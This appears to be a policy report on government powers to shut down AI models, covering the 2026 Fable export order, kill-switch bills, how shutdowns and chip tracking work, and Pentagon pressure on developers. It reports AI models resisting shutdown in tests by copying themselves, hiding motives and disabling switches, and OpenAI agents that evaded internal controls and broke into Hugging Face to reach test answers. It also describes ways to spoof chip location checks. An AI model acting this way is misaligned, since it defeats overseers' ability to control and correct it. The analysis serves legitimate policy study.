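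The encryption rules also offer a model for a less drastic order. They treat putting certain encryption software online for people abroad as an export unless the provider takes precautions. For some products, these include checking whether a foreign computer's internet address appears to belong to a foreign government and requiring recipients to acknowledge the restrictions. The rules cover downloaded copies, so they do not settle Fable's case. But an order that let Anthropic block certain locations while serving everyone else would have been much easier to obey than one based on nationality. Some users would have disguised their location, as Italians apparently did during the ChatGPT ban.

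### Legion's lawsuit

Anthropic called the order disproportionate but did not challenge it in court. It had recently filed for a stock market listing at a valuation above $900 billion, so it had good reason to prefer a quick settlement to a long case.

One of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued instead. Legion is an American company that makes software for lawyers, and it had developers in Canada who were Canadian citizens. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the directive, arguing that the government had exceeded its powers under the 2018 Act and that Legion's contract gave it a right to use Fable 5. According to Business Standard, Legion described the harm as "immediate, irreparable and existential", because competitors in AI move too fast for a company to recover lost time.

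The government might have replied that its order concerned only foreigners, and that Anthropic had itself decided to cut off Legion's American staff. Lutnick's reported remark to Amodei would have weakened that defence.

Legion dropped its claims within a week of the order's withdrawal (Sawicki 2026). Courts usually decline to rule on an order that is no longer in effect. Lutnick had reserved the right to reimpose the licence, which might have allowed the case to continue, but nobody tested this. The next company to receive such a letter will therefore face the same legal uncertainty and the same threat of criminal penalties if it guesses wrong.

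### Customers and allies

Customers lost a product they had lawfully bought, without notice or a chance to object. The law firm Spencer Fane explains that their contracts often did not suit an 18-day outage, because agreements for online services usually give a credit for a short outage and let the customer leave only after a very long one. The firm advises companies to cover government-ordered shutdowns in their contracts and to make sure they can switch to another model.

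Network defenders also lost a tool for finding flaws before attackers do. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the loss weakened the cyber capabilities of American allies and left them uncertain about what would come next. If weaker models could do what the Amazon researchers had made Fable do, losing access to that jailbreak did little to hinder attackers.

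The order treated allies and rivals alike. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, yet British users needed a licence, as Russian users did. By contrast, the earlier US AI Diffusion Rule had put 18 allies in a favoured group for chips. When access to Mythos began to return, American organisations got it first, and on 30 June Anthropic was still discussing access for its international partners.

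An allied government has few good ways to protect itself. It could ask an American developer to install a copy of a model on servers in its own country, but that would mean sending the weights abroad, which US export law covers more clearly than any other transaction. It could use open-weight models instead, but the best of those are Chinese, and Beijing's draft export rules could restrict future releases.

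## Laws that would let the state shut a model down

The United States has no law written for shutting down a dangerous AI model, so the Commerce Department had to use an export control to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. Several legislators want to create such a law, usually under the name "kill switch". The term can mean a company's technical ability to stop its own model or a government's legal power to order a shutdown, and a law can provide for one without the other. The European Commission can already seek a model's withdrawal or recall under the AI Act, but the procedure isn't designed for an emergency that unfolds in hours.

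Klaassen and Frazier warn that the American proposals don't make clear who decides, what the switch turns off, or when officials could justify using it. A workable law also has to specify how fast the company must act and who can overturn the order. Deciding what to turn off is complicated because many copies of a popular model run at once.

### How a company switches off a model

Suppose a developer's model runs in twenty data centres. The developer rents some of them for its own service, and two cloud companies use the others to sell the model to their customers. Each site keeps copies of the model's weights in its chips' memory. When a customer sends a request, a program called a gateway checks the customer's account and passes the request to an available copy.

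The developer first sets its gateways to refuse new requests for the model, which can take minutes. Answers already under way continue until they finish, so engineers also have to stop the programs that run the copies. The cloud companies have their own gateways and must repeat the procedure, so the developer needs contracts that oblige them to do it at any hour. If the developer has installed a copy on a closed network, such as a military one, someone on site may have to turn it off.

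Agents are harder to stop. An agent consists of a model and an ordinary program that carries out the model's instructions, returns the results and requests the next instruction. Without the model, the agent can't make new decisions, but any script it has started, server it has rented or malicious code it has planted on somebody else's computer will keep running. Some businesses also set their agents to switch to another company's model when the first one fails, so those agents may carry on working.

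The developer's own staff may reach the model through internal systems that bypass the public gateways. Training runs on separate clusters, and stopping it leaves the most recent saved version. After a full shutdown, the weights are still in storage, so the developer can restart the model if the order was a mistake. The shutdown doesn't affect copies that other people have downloaded or stolen.

Anthropic switched off both of its models within hours in June, but neither was resisting shutdown. A rogue agent with access to a company's internal systems might start copies of itself under another name or tamper with the shutdown controls, so the company has to keep those controls where the agent can't change them. Some models have already interfered with shutdown in tests. Semafor reports that their methods include copying themselves, hiding their motives and disabling the switch.

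### SB 1047 and the federal bills

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. The bill would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown", according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. A full shutdown meant stopping training and every copy of the model that the developer controlled. Operators of large computing clusters would have needed a similar ability to cut off their customers. The companies would have controlled these shutdowns. California's attorney general could have asked a court to intervene, but no official could have ordered a shutdown directly.

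Critics feared that SB 1047 would crush the open-source AI community, according to TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’*. The bill partly addressed that concern by covering only copies under the developer's control.

The AI Kill Switch Act would also let the federal government order shutdowns. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The draft on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, eight days before the disclosure, although Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* reports concerns that the bill was a knee-jerk reaction to the incident. The June order probably helped prompt the bill, since the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) says the Commerce Department had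 to "awkwardly use an export law".

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to AI systems whose development took computing power worth more than $100 million at current cloud prices. As computing gets cheaper, developers could use more of it before reaching the limit. The bill would cover a company that runs such a system, offers it to others as an online service and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. That could include a cloud company that resells another company's model, but not a developer that only publishes weights. The Homeland Security secretary would have to update these definitions within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year after that.

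The bill would require covered companies to be able to stop the model from running, cut off all its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down completely. It does not mention training separately. Companies would also have to report an incident within 15 days of learning of it.

The secretary could issue an emergency order after consulting the Commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, but only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Any of four events would count:

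- The system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions without permission.

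Only one of these requires damage, so an agent that gave itself extra permissions to finish a coding task might count. The secretary's response would have to be proportionate, though, which should rule out shutting down the whole service over something so small.

A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and records of its activity, warn users where practicable and confirm that it had complied. Homeland Security would then check its compliance. The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force during the review. The secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of receiving it.

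Anthropic had no such timetable in June, when the order lasted 18 days. Under the bill, it would have had an answer within about a week, with silence counting as a refusal. However, the bill sets no end date for an order and does not require the secretary to lift it once the danger has passed.

Fines could reach $2 million a day for breaking the law's general requirements and $20 million a day for violating its emergency provisions, for example by defying an order. At the higher rate, a company that only just met the revenue test would lose a year's revenue from the system in 25 days, though the largest developers could hold out longer.

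Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, has proposed a simpler law, the AI Emergency Button Act. It would require anyone selling an advanced model in the United States to have a kill switch, but the company would decide when to use it. On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. Rand Paul, another Republican, blocked it, objecting that the requirement was too open-ended and asking whether doctors would have to build a switch into software that analyses prescriptions. According to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks instead, but Kennedy rejected this as a further delay.

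The Stop Rogue AI Act is meant to help organisations control the AI agents that enter their networks. The Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026) says the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal standards agency, would publish guidance on finding agents, verifying who built them and revoking their access. Federal agencies and their contractors would have to apply these safeguards when buying and using agents. A hospital could then shut an agent out of its own network, but the agent might keep running elsewhere. The announcement doesn't mention any power for the government to order a model's shutdown.

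None of the three federal bills had become law by early December 2026. Any that have not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

### California's plan for emergency orders

Newsom revived the idea of a shutdown requirement in an executive order on 18 September 2026, two years after the veto. He told state agencies to consult experts and recommend changes to the law by 16 November, but the order did not itself require companies to install a switch. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026) reports that the order called for an independent organisation to verify continuously that any switch would work.

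The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, puts the main responsibility on the developer. According to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, each large developer would work with its cloud providers to prepare a shutdown plan that covers stopping training, disabling agents and restricting access. Independent evaluators would test the plan. Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* lists failures they would look for, such as a model resisting shutdown or copying its weights elsewhere, or outsiders gaining access to the shutdown controls.

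State officials could step in if the developer was unable or unwilling to act. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* says they would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or of a serious risk that humans would lose control. Their order would take effect immediately and stay in force while a court reviewed it, although the developer could ask the court to suspend it sooner. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the danger, so they could not close an entire service if blocking one group of accounts was enough. They would have to lift the order once the immediate danger had passed, and the state's Office of Emergency Services would then investigate.

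| | SB 1047 (2024) | AI Kill Switch Act | California's 2026 plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could order a shutdown | Nobody in government directly | Homeland Security secretary | State officials, if the developer does not act |
| Evidence needed | Left to the developer | An incident has occurred | Compelling evidence of imminent catastrophe or serious risk of losing control |
| What companies must be able to stop | Training and copies they control | Running copies and user access | Training, agents and access |
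| Review of an order | None needed | Secretary, then a federal appeals court | A court, which could suspend the order |
| Status in December 2026 | Vetoed | Not law | Recommendations only |

The federal bill and California's plan differ mainly in when officials could act. California could order a shutdown before any harm, when a shutdown is most useful but the evidence for it is weakest. The federal secretary would have to wait for an incident, but some qualifying incidents are so minor that this requirement might not delay an order much.

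California's report also proposes a power to limit recursive self-improvement. Developers would report every quarter how they divide their computing power, including how much goes to AI systems doing AI research. The state could cap that share if it judged the risk unacceptable. Unlike a shutdown order, which acts on one dangerous model, a cap could slow the development of the next one.

The cap would be difficult to draft. Wiblin points out that companies could relabel AI research unless the law defined the term carefully. A cap on the share of computing power would also let the absolute amount grow, so a company that doubled its chips could double its automated research and still comply.

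CalMatters reported that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, promised to put "real shutdown authority into law". Wiblin notes that Becerra did not mention the cap in his response to the report. Anthropic welcomed the report's attention to independent evaluation.

The legislature returns on 7 December, but an ordinary law passed in 2027 would not take effect until January 2028. With a two-thirds vote in both houses, legislators could make it take effect as soon as it is signed. Democrats hold more than two-thirds of the seats, though needing so many votes could force them to weaken the law. Becerra could also call a special session, where a law could pass by simple majority and take effect about three months after the session ended.

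If companies then challenge the law in court, Wiblin expects them to argue that it violates free speech, reaches beyond California's borders and lets officials shut down a model without due process. The argument about borders is serious because an order meant to prevent a catastrophe would usually have to stop the model for customers everywhere, including those in states that chose not to have such a law.

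### Would a switch have stopped the Hugging Face attack?

In the July incident, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. According to Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026), the agents combined weaknesses in OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face's servers to reach a database holding the test answers. MeriTalk reported that OpenAI later acknowledged the agents had also accessed four other online services.

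OpenAI could probably have stopped the agents quickly if it had known what they were doing. But they had evaded its internal controls, and the company worked out what they had done only after the attack was over. This account is from a Washington Post passage quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Proposal Would Forbid 'AI Oligarchs From Building Machines Humans Cannot*.

The government would have learned of the attack on Hugging Face even later. According to California's complaint against OpenAI, the attack lasted about two and a half days, and the AI Kill Switch Act would give a company 15 days to report. If OpenAI had noticed the attack as it began and reported it at the 48-hour deadline that California's panel wants, officials would have had about 12 hours left to understand the report and issue an order. Better monitoring and a more secure test environment would have helped more than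 a government kill switch. In *Out of Bounds*, Mehta (2026) sees deep flaws in both the leading developers' security practices and government oversight.

It is also doubtful whether the federal bill would have allowed an order, because its definitions of an incident exclude "red-teaming or other structured testing" and OpenAI's agents escaped during a test. Homeland Security could argue that the test ended when the agents left the controlled environment, but the bill contains no such rule.

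The sponsors say the bill would also deal with the Fable case, in which a jailbreak let people misuse the model. Unless the misuse had caused mass deaths or huge losses, it would be hard to fit into any of the four categories. Both events the sponsors cite might therefore fall outside the emergency power, though the companies would still have had to maintain the ability to shut their models down.

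A state power to shut models down would be more useful against a developer that knows about a danger and refuses to act, or that wants to restart a model too soon. After the Hugging Face attack, for example, officials with California's proposed power might have kept the unreleased model off until an independent evaluator had checked OpenAI's repairs, if they could show that the danger was still imminent. The Fable dispute may have involved a refusal, if David Sacks is right that Anthropic declined to fix or withdraw the model, but officials would still have needed to show that the jailbreak was as dangerous as they believed.

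The Stop Rogue AI Act might have helped Hugging Face notice the intruders, because the bill promotes monitoring that could have picked up their activity. An inventory of approved agents would not have listed them, since they broke in.

### Models beyond the developer's reach

A shutdown order does little about open weights, and California's report acknowledges that models on independent servers are difficult to disable. Officials could order American cloud companies to stop running an open model, but not a company with its own chips in another country. Adam Thierer of R Street told Reason that American law "does not govern Chinese systems" and could put American developers at a disadvantage. Customers who fear a sudden government shutdown may also have a new reason to prefer open models.

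Supporters can reply that closed models caused the incidents that worry them most. Lieu said on 6 August that the bill should pass this year because advanced closed-weight models were already hacking other companies (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026)). The best closed models are also several months ahead of the open ones, so a switch would apply to models with some dangerous abilities before open models had them. The switch would become less useful as open models caught up.

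A law could try to close the gap by requiring open-weight developers to keep control of every copy, but they could comply only by not publishing the weights. The AI Kill Switch Act leaves this open to dispute because it requires the secretary, when revising its definitions, to consider how developers release their weights.

### Hospitals and businesses that depend on the model

Switching off a widely used model could itself endanger people, because hospitals may use it to summarise patients' records and power companies may use it to plan repairs. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) says the federal bill has raised concerns about whether businesses could keep operating.

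The bill would require Homeland Security to consider whether companies should be able to respond in graduated steps, by slowing a model down, disabling one of its abilities or moving customers to an earlier version, and whether such measures might disrupt critical infrastructure. In June Anthropic left its older models running, so customers could fall back on them. But a hospital can't safely switch to an older version mid-shift unless it has already tested that version on the same work. The older version may also have the fault that led to the order.

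### Political abuse

Thierer's strongest objection is that officials could misuse the switch. He considers government control over a communications technology especially dangerous and thinks it conflicts with the First Amendment. In 2010 legislators proposed an emergency "internet kill switch" and then abandoned it, partly because concentrating control in the government could threaten free speech and create a single point of failure.

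The AI Kill Switch Act gives some support to this fear. After an incident, the secretary could order the suspension of a user whom the department identified as likely to break the law or the service's terms. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident, but a hostile administration might interpret that requirement loosely.

Supporters can reply that the bill would require evidence of an incident, a report to Congress and review by a named court, none of which Anthropic was promised in June. This is a good argument for replacing the export power, but the bill would leave that power in place. An administration that couldn't meet the new law's requirements could still send another "is informed" letter. Congress could prevent this by making the new procedure the only way to order a model's shutdown, which would also protect companies from orders motivated by their politics.

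### A false sense of safety

Thierer also warns of a "false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the government's minimum and stop competing to do better. A company with a certified switch might run riskier tests because it expected it could stop them. The controls would also attract attackers, since anyone who took them over could shut down a service that millions of people use.

Supporters reply that there is currently no minimum. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told the BBC in June that the industry "has a gas pedal, but it doesn't have a brake pedal", according to MyJoyOnline's *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI goes rogue*. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group that supports the federal bill, compares shutdown controls to the brakes that let a car go fast. He expects developers who can stop their agents to win customers in riskier markets.

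The safety a switch provides depends on how realistically someone tests it. A company can write a convincing shutdown plan and still discover in an emergency that a cloud provider's night staff lack the authority to carry it out. An evaluator would learn more from a drill than from reading the plan. In the drill, the company would switch off a live model, perhaps one region at a time, while a second team plays an agent trying to keep it running. Hospitals and other customers could use the same drill to test their backups.

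## Chips that report their location or can be disabled

An order to shut down a model has no effect on copies that run on somebody else's chips. Researchers have therefore proposed putting a control into the chip or the software that runs it. In the mildest design, the chip helps to prove its location. In a stricter one, it stops working unless somebody keeps renewing its licence. In the strictest, an official or a company can switch it off remotely. Of these, only location checks have reached the market.

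All three designs rely on digital signatures. The signer keeps a secret number, called a private key, and publishes a matching public key. Anyone with the public key can confirm that a message came from the signer and that nobody has altered it.

### Measuring distance with a signal

A location check requires the chip to have its own private key, which should never leave the chip. Advanced AI chips already have one. A trusted computer at a known location, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number and sends it back, and the server records how long the reply took. Each number is new, so nobody can reuse an old answer.

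A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond. If a server receives a chip's reply 10 milliseconds after sending a request, the signal took at most 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is within about 1,000 km of the server.

The reply time gives only an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server. The chip takes time to sign its reply, network equipment delays the signal and cables rarely run straight, so a chip that replies in 10 milliseconds may be only a street away. Only a fast reply is strong evidence of where a chip is. Suppose a company in the Malaysian state of Johor has chips that reply to a server in Singapore within 1 millisecond. They must be within 100 km of the server. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km from Singapore, would need at least 26 milliseconds. A reply after 40 milliseconds could come from either place, so it would be hardly any evidence of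 the chips' location.

The servers therefore have to be close to the chips, especially near a border. A chip that replies to a Hanoi server in 2 milliseconds must be within 200 km of it, but the Chinese border is less than 150 km from Hanoi, so the chip could still be in China. Each server's measurement places the chip within a circle, and with several servers, the chip must lie where all the circles overlap. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes how to combine such measurements over the internet or satellite networks.

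Delaying a chip's replies makes it seem farther away, but a smuggler needs it to seem closer. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, warn that private fibre lines and other fast connections could do this by carrying replies faster than an operator would expect. Radio signals travel through the air at about 300 km per millisecond, so a chip using a radio link could be up to 1,500 km away and still reply within a 10-millisecond round trip. An attacker could also take over a landmark server and falsify the times. The most serious attack would be to extract a chip's private key, which could let a computer in Johor answer for a chip in Shenzhen.

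A chip that fails the location check keeps working. The failure only gives officials a reason to question the owner, and the cause may be innocent, such as a broken network card. The check also can't work while chips are in a crate or a warehouse, and Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that smugglers typically divert chips in transit. Before officials could treat a missing response as a warning, they would need a register of exported chips with a deadline for each chip's first response.

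Avellar and Grunewald think a location-reporting system could be running in about a year. They cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the chip's software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the system's servers. By comparison, prosecutors in the Super Micro case allege that servers worth about $510 million went to China within a few weeks. A rudimentary version of the system has worked on Nvidia's H100, but that does not show it would withstand a determined smuggler.

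One proposed cross-check on a chip's location needs no new software. Officials would choose a chip by its serial number and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send it to a nearby American embassy or consulate. An owner whose chip was secretly in another country would struggle to get it back in time. The burden on honest owners would be small, since data centres already swap out faulty chips. One American supercomputing centre replaced about 0.45% of its 1,056 restricted chips a year.

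### Licences that run out and switches that turn chips off

Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, described a renewable licence for chips in a 2024 working paper. Each chip holds the licence issuer's public key, its own identity number and a meter that records how much the chip has run. The issuer, which could be the manufacturer or a government agency, signs a licence that allows that chip a fixed amount of use. The chip checks the signature and counts down the allowance. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops or slows down unless it has a new licence. RAND called this offline licensing because the owner can load the licence without connecting the chip to the internet.

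If each licence lasts 90 days and a chip is stolen on day 30, the thief gets 60 days of use. The issuer can then stop the chip without finding it by refusing to renew the licence. Shorter licences would leave the thief less time but make lawful customers more vulnerable to a fault at the issuer. A two-day failure of the licensing system could stop every chip if licences lasted one day, but would cause little trouble if they lasted 90.

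The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed a similar operating licence in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024). It found that leading companies' chips already had many of the necessary features, but that these needed better protection against tampering. Because the chip is in the owner's building, the owner can attack it with laboratory equipment, for example by disturbing the power supply just as the chip checks a signature. A software update can add a location check to recent chips. A meter that the owner can't reset would probably need new hardware, which takes years to design and manufacture.

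RAND also described a less drastic restriction, which it called a fixed set, where a chip could exchange data at full speed only with a predetermined group of other chips. The owner could run models on a small group but could not join thousands of chips into a cluster for training.

A chip that can be disabled remotely stores the public key of whoever is allowed to switch it off. That person or organisation signs a command naming the chip, and the chip stops once it has checked the signature. If the chip is connected to the internet, a remote switch acts faster than a licence, but a smuggler can keep the chip working by keeping it offline so that the command never arrives.

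Remote disabling already works on other machines. In 2022 Russian troops took farm machinery worth almost $5 million from a John Deere dealer in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol, and the dealer's side locked it remotely after it reached Chechnya. A chip could also work out its own location and restrict itself without an outside command, a method called geofencing. But anyone who can feed the chip a false location can unlock it.

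### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, which would make the Commerce Department require checks on exported AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version 42–0 in March 2026, shortly after the Super Micro indictment, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). Huizenga then offered it as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The table compares the original bill, U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), with the later text, U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026).

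| | May 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the requirement | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |
| What exported chips need | Location verification | Any approved way to check reliably whether someone has diverted them to a country of concern |
| Disabling | Commerce must study ways to change how illicitly acquired chips function | Commerce is not directed to require a kill switch or geofencing |

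The June text lists location checks by landmark server as one option. Commerce could instead accept periodic on-site audits, or a statement from a trusted American company that it still controls its chips. It could set different requirements for different regions and companies, and waive them if they unduly burdened American competitiveness. The Act would not require physical hardware changes for location checks, and it would not apply to chips inside the United States.

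The department could also keep a record of every covered exported chip, with its location and current user. This may prove more useful than any particular verification technique, since inspectors and landmark servers both need a list to check their results against. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits without requiring them to be random or at short notice. A dishonest owner who is warned of an audit could set up dummy servers, like those in the Super Micro case.

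Supporters and opponents disagree about whether the bill could lead to a kill switch. The Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act* argues that the bill explicitly forbids one, but the wording is weaker than that. The bill cannot be read as requiring a kill switch, but it preserves the Commerce Department's other enforcement powers. The department might still try to make a switch a condition of an export licence under the 2018 Act.

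On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, became the last congressional leader to agree to include the bill in the final defence package. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* cites people familiar with the matter who said the bill had changed little. The package was not yet law, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. If it becomes law in December with the June deadline intact, Commerce will have until December 2027 to impose the requirement.

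### From "no kill switches" to compulsory tracking

China objected to chip tracking before any American law required it. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain the alleged risk of back doors, or hidden ways into a system, in its H20 chip. Washington had just allowed Nvidia to resume selling the chip in China. The regulator cited American legislators' calls for tracking and American experts' claims that Nvidia's location and remote shutdown technology was mature. It published no evidence that the H20 contained either technology, and Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. Beijing may have been worried, but the summons also suited its policy of moving buyers to Huawei.

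On 5 August Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, published a statement titled "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware." He argued that a permanent switch in the hardware would give hackers a single point to attack, and that no secret back door is good. He compared such a switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. Reber did not object to software that helps owners find or monitor their devices, as long as the owners know about it and choose to use it.

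That December, Nvidia introduced monitoring software of this kind. Customers could choose whether to install it, and Nvidia said it contained no kill switch, according to Geo News' *New Nvidia software to help trace AI chips' location*. Chinese officials still warned the company against tracking features.

The software, called Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that customers install a small open-source program on their servers to collect data about the chips and send it to an Nvidia cloud service. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the service uses this data and communication delays to assess whether the chips are where they should be. It can also confirm cryptographically that a chip is genuine, but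 only for the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. The software works on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, but without that confirmation.

On 30 November 2026, a day before Huang was due to face questions from three House committees, Nvidia made the software compulsory for neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power) outside the United States. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the software is free and lets operators prove to BIS inspectors which chips they have and where those chips are. Eastland notes that Nvidia and others in the industry had earlier called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible.

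Nvidia said the software already covered more than 100,000 chips, which is fewer than the blacklisted Singapore company Megaspeed imported on its own. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia announced no penalties for customers that fail to comply. Nvidia also gave no start date and has published no results on how often the software detects a missing chip. It plans to keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery.

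Even a perfect location check would not show who was using a chip. Trading Center's *Azioni Nvidia, controlli obbligatori per i neocloud esteri* gives the example of a server that stays in the same room while its owner rents it to a different customer. Chinese companies get at least as much computing power from renting chips abroad as from smuggling them, so Nvidia also has to check its customers' customers.

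### The Clipper chip

The United States tried to build government access into a chip once before. In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which the National Security Agency had designed to encrypt telephone calls. Each chip had its own key, and two government agencies each held half of a copy of that key. Police with legal authority for a wiretap could obtain both halves and decrypt the calls.

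Before a call, the chip sent a block of data called the Law Enforcement Access Field. It contained the chip's identity number, the key for that call encrypted with the chip's own key, and a checksum, a 16-bit number used to detect errors or tampering. The receiving chip decrypted the call only if the checksum was correct.

In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that the checksum was too short. It had 16 bits and therefore only 65,536 possible values, so a computer could generate random blocks until one passed. Blaze's test device needed about 42 minutes on average. The other chip then accepted the call, but police who intercepted the block could not recover the key from it, so a criminal could use the government's strong encryption and escape its wiretaps.

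The flaw is evidence that specialists designing a control in secret can miss a way around it that an outsider finds within about a year. Anyone designing a chip licence should therefore publish the design and pay people to attack it before millions of chips depend on it. The flaw is poor evidence for Nvidia's warning that hackers will take over back doors, because it did not let outsiders listen to calls.

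Clipper also failed commercially. The government ordered thousands of AT&T's encrypting telephones, but few private customers wanted them, and foreigners had little reason to buy a telephone whose keys the US government held. People could use free encryption software instead. By 1996 the plan was effectively over. Buyers of AI chips have fewer alternatives, since Huawei's chips provide far less computing power in total than Nvidia's. They may accept an American control that telephone customers rejected, at least until Huawei or another supplier catches up.

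### The security argument

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that even location verification would make chips less secure and could endanger the systems they power. Any program that sends information out of a data centre gives attackers a target, and a list of the locations of thousands of AI chips would interest foreign spies. But a program that can only read data is much less dangerous than one that can stop the chip. Nvidia's program is also open source, so outsiders can check it for faults.

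A remote switch carries a far larger risk, because someone who stole the signing key could stop chips in hospitals, banks and power companies at once. Governments have lost control of access they arranged for themselves before. In 2024, American officials disclosed that Chinese hackers had broken into telephone companies and copied information covered by court-ordered surveillance requests.

The lawful holder could abuse the switch as well. In June 2026 the US government required a licence for both British and Russian users of Anthropic's models, and a foreign government might reasonably wonder whether its chips would keep working during a trade dispute. A designer could reduce both risks by requiring signatures from several independent organisations and limiting how many chips a single command can stop. Clipper's divided keys had a similar purpose. These protections would also slow a justified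 order to disable chips.

A smuggled chip works for its full life unless it has an off switch or a licence that expires. Officials may learn exactly which company has the chip and still be unable to stop its use, because the police in that country won't cooperate. A location check can, however, help them catch later shipments. Better checks might also let the US government relax other controls, and the Chip Security Act would ask the Commerce Department to recommend more flexible export rules for chips with such checks.

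A licence that expires seems easier to justify for this purpose than a remote switch. It still works when a smuggler disconnects the chip from the network, and the lawful owner knows when it will expire. But nobody has yet shown that such a licence can withstand years of tampering by a well-funded government, so location checks and surprise inspections look like the better option for now.

None of these designs would do much about the chips already in use. In October 2025 Huang said Nvidia had shipped about 4 million Hopper processors and 6 million Blackwells, counting each Blackwell as two because it contains two pieces of silicon. That makes about 7 million physical chips, not including the year of sales since then. Fleet Intelligence covers perhaps 1% or 2% of them. Nvidia says none has a kill switch, and smugglers would be unlikely to install an update that added one.

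## Blacklisting and compelling a developer

A government can also pressure a developer as its customer. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, buys AI models and can exclude a supplier from its work. In 2026 it excluded Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human control. A court in California ruled against the government, but an appeals court in Washington upheld a separate order that keeps Claude out of Pentagon work.

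### Three powers over a supplier

The mildest power is to set the terms of a contract. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put a right to "any lawful use" into every Pentagon contract for AI services. A developer that objects can decline the contract, and the Pentagon can buy from someone else.

Exclusion goes further because it also affects a company's sales to other contractors. American law lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier that poses a "supply chain risk", for example because its software might contain hidden code for a foreign spy agency. A contractor that uses the excluded product in a planning tool for the army has to remove it, but can still use the product in work for other customers.

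The Defense Production Act, a 1950 Korean War law, gives the US government its strongest power over a developer. It lets the president require a company to accept a government order and fill it before anyone else's. President Trump invoked it in 2020 to get ventilators from General Motors. President Biden's 2023 reporting rule for large AI models relied on another part of the Act, which lets the government demand information from industry. A compulsory order falls well short of nationalisation, because the company is paid and its ownership doesn't change.

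Hegseth threatened to use the Act against Anthropic but never did, so no court has decided what the Act could force a developer to do. The government's case would be strongest if it demanded a model the company already sells. Forcing the company to remove limits on use would be harder, because the regulations under the Act normally let a supplier reject an order if the buyer won't accept its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could argue that its usage policy is such a term, though the Commerce Department can override a supplier's right to refuse.

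Forcing a company to retrain a model without its safeguards would be harder still. The regulations normally let a supplier reject orders for products it doesn't supply, and a retrained Claude would arguably be a new product. The power to compel orders also doesn't cover employment contracts, so engineers could resign rather than do the work.

### How the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out

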